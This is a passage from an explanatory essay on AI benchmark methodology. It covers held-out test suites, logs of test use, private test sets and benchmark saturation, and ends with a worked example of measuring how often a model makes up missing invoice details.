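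Suites add another problem because they combine many rankings into one. The essay notes that adding weak models to popular suites can change how the strongest models rank. In its introduction to an October 2026 interview, Quanta Magazine summarized Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

A developer choosing among its own versions is less affected by the problem of unknown training data, since it knows what each version was trained on. But the ranking studies are little reassurance, because they mostly compare models that differ by a good deal. Two versions from the same month may differ by half a point, which a 500-item test can't detect. A stable ranking also doesn't help with a finding such as "makes up a missing detail in 29 of 52 cases", which is a score rather than a rank.

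### Separate suites, a log and new items

The standard safeguard is to use one suite for development and keep another out of every decision. When the Allen Institute for AI developed Tülu 3, a family of open models, in 2024, it used one group of benchmarks to guide its decisions and set a second group aside until the end.

Holding out a suite of public benchmarks keeps a team's development decisions from overfitting to it, but doesn't protect against contamination in the base model. Newer designs such as OWE-Bench therefore put the hidden cases in a separate grader that the agent can't reach.

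Holding out items reduces statistical precision. If a team's models score about 70% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.4 points. If the team splits the items into 700 for development and 300 held out, the errors are 1.7 and 2.6 points, so it can confirm a large improvement on the held-out set but not a small one. Splitting the items repeatedly, as in the prompt experiment, makes better use of them. This works for choosing between finished candidates, but not once people have read the items and changed the model in response.

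The team also has to avoid using the held-out set to choose between versions. If it scores three equally good finalists on 300 held-out items and keeps the best, luck raises the winning score by about 2.2 points on average. It is better to settle on one version first and accept whatever score it gets. If the team goes back to fix the model after a disappointing score, those 300 items become development items, and the next version needs new held-out items.

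A log of test use lets other people judge how much of a score may be luck. Each entry records the date, the model version, the suite, whether anyone looked at subscores or single items, and what the team decided afterwards. A reader who sees a score of 73.8% with 20 tries in the log can compare it with the table of lucky gains. Keeping a log takes almost no effort if the harness writes it automatically, but it won't include test questions that an engineer pastes into a chat window. A public leaderboard could do the same by publishing every submission.

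New test items protect best against overfitting, because no earlier decision can have depended on them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that competitions are a good source of such items. Competitions supply new tasks continually, and independent teams work on each task in parallel for a limited time, which leaves less opportunity for leaks.

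Writing and checking the new items takes experts many hours. The new items may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so last year's 70% and this year's 66% aren't comparable. The team can also run the old version of the model on the new items and report the difference between the two versions' scores.

### Private sets and saturation

A private test set can keep developers from training on its questions, but in practice it is only partly private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that a company that serves its own model receives every prompt Arena's users send to it. The company also receives any private questions a tester sends to the model, so the test can leak unless the company agrees not to keep the prompts. Outsiders also can't check private questions for faults.

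One large study questions whether private sets stay useful for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. They compare the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_{\Delta}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

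Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the two scores. An *S* near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise, and an *S* near 0 means the test still separates the models well. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated (*S* of at least 0.7). Private benchmarks did no better than public ones.

That comparison rests on only four private benchmarks, which is too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The total of 29 also depends on a choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with *n* items had only √*n*, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. On a 1,000-item test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth 90.5%, their method gives an *S* of 0.96, which counts as very high saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.24, which counts as low. When they used the full number of items,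 only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five categories, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29.

Saturation differs from overfitting. If five models all score 95% on a public test and 95% on new questions of the same kind, the test is saturated, but the models haven't overfitted to it. They have learned the task, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as a good outcome. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on a public test and 50%, 55% and 75% on new questions, the public scores are all too high, but the test isn't saturated because it still separates the models.

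A private test set can prevent inflated scores and still become too easy as models improve. The study measured only whether tests still separate the best models. Checking whether private sets prevent inflated scores would require comparing scores on the private and public items with scores on new ones.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, rotating hidden subsets, new items added regularly, and rules written in advance for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Such rules also matter for finding weaknesses, because the few remaining failures on a saturated test may come mostly from faulty items. A team that keeps working on those failures can end up training its model to reproduce mistakes in the answer key.

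The developer of model C can apply most of this to its invoice problem. In this invented case, the team collects 400 new requests that each leave out a necessary detail, uses 250 for development and locks away the other 150. It trains 20 versions and logs every run. The best version makes up a detail in 10 of the 250 development requests, or 4%. The team commits to that version and tests it once on the locked requests, where it makes up a detail in 12 of 150, or 8%.

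The team should report the 8%, because it used the 4% in choosing the version. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%, still far below the old model's 56% on 52 requests. If the team had found 60 cases in the 150 locked requests, it would have had to start again and collect another 150 requests before testing the next fix.
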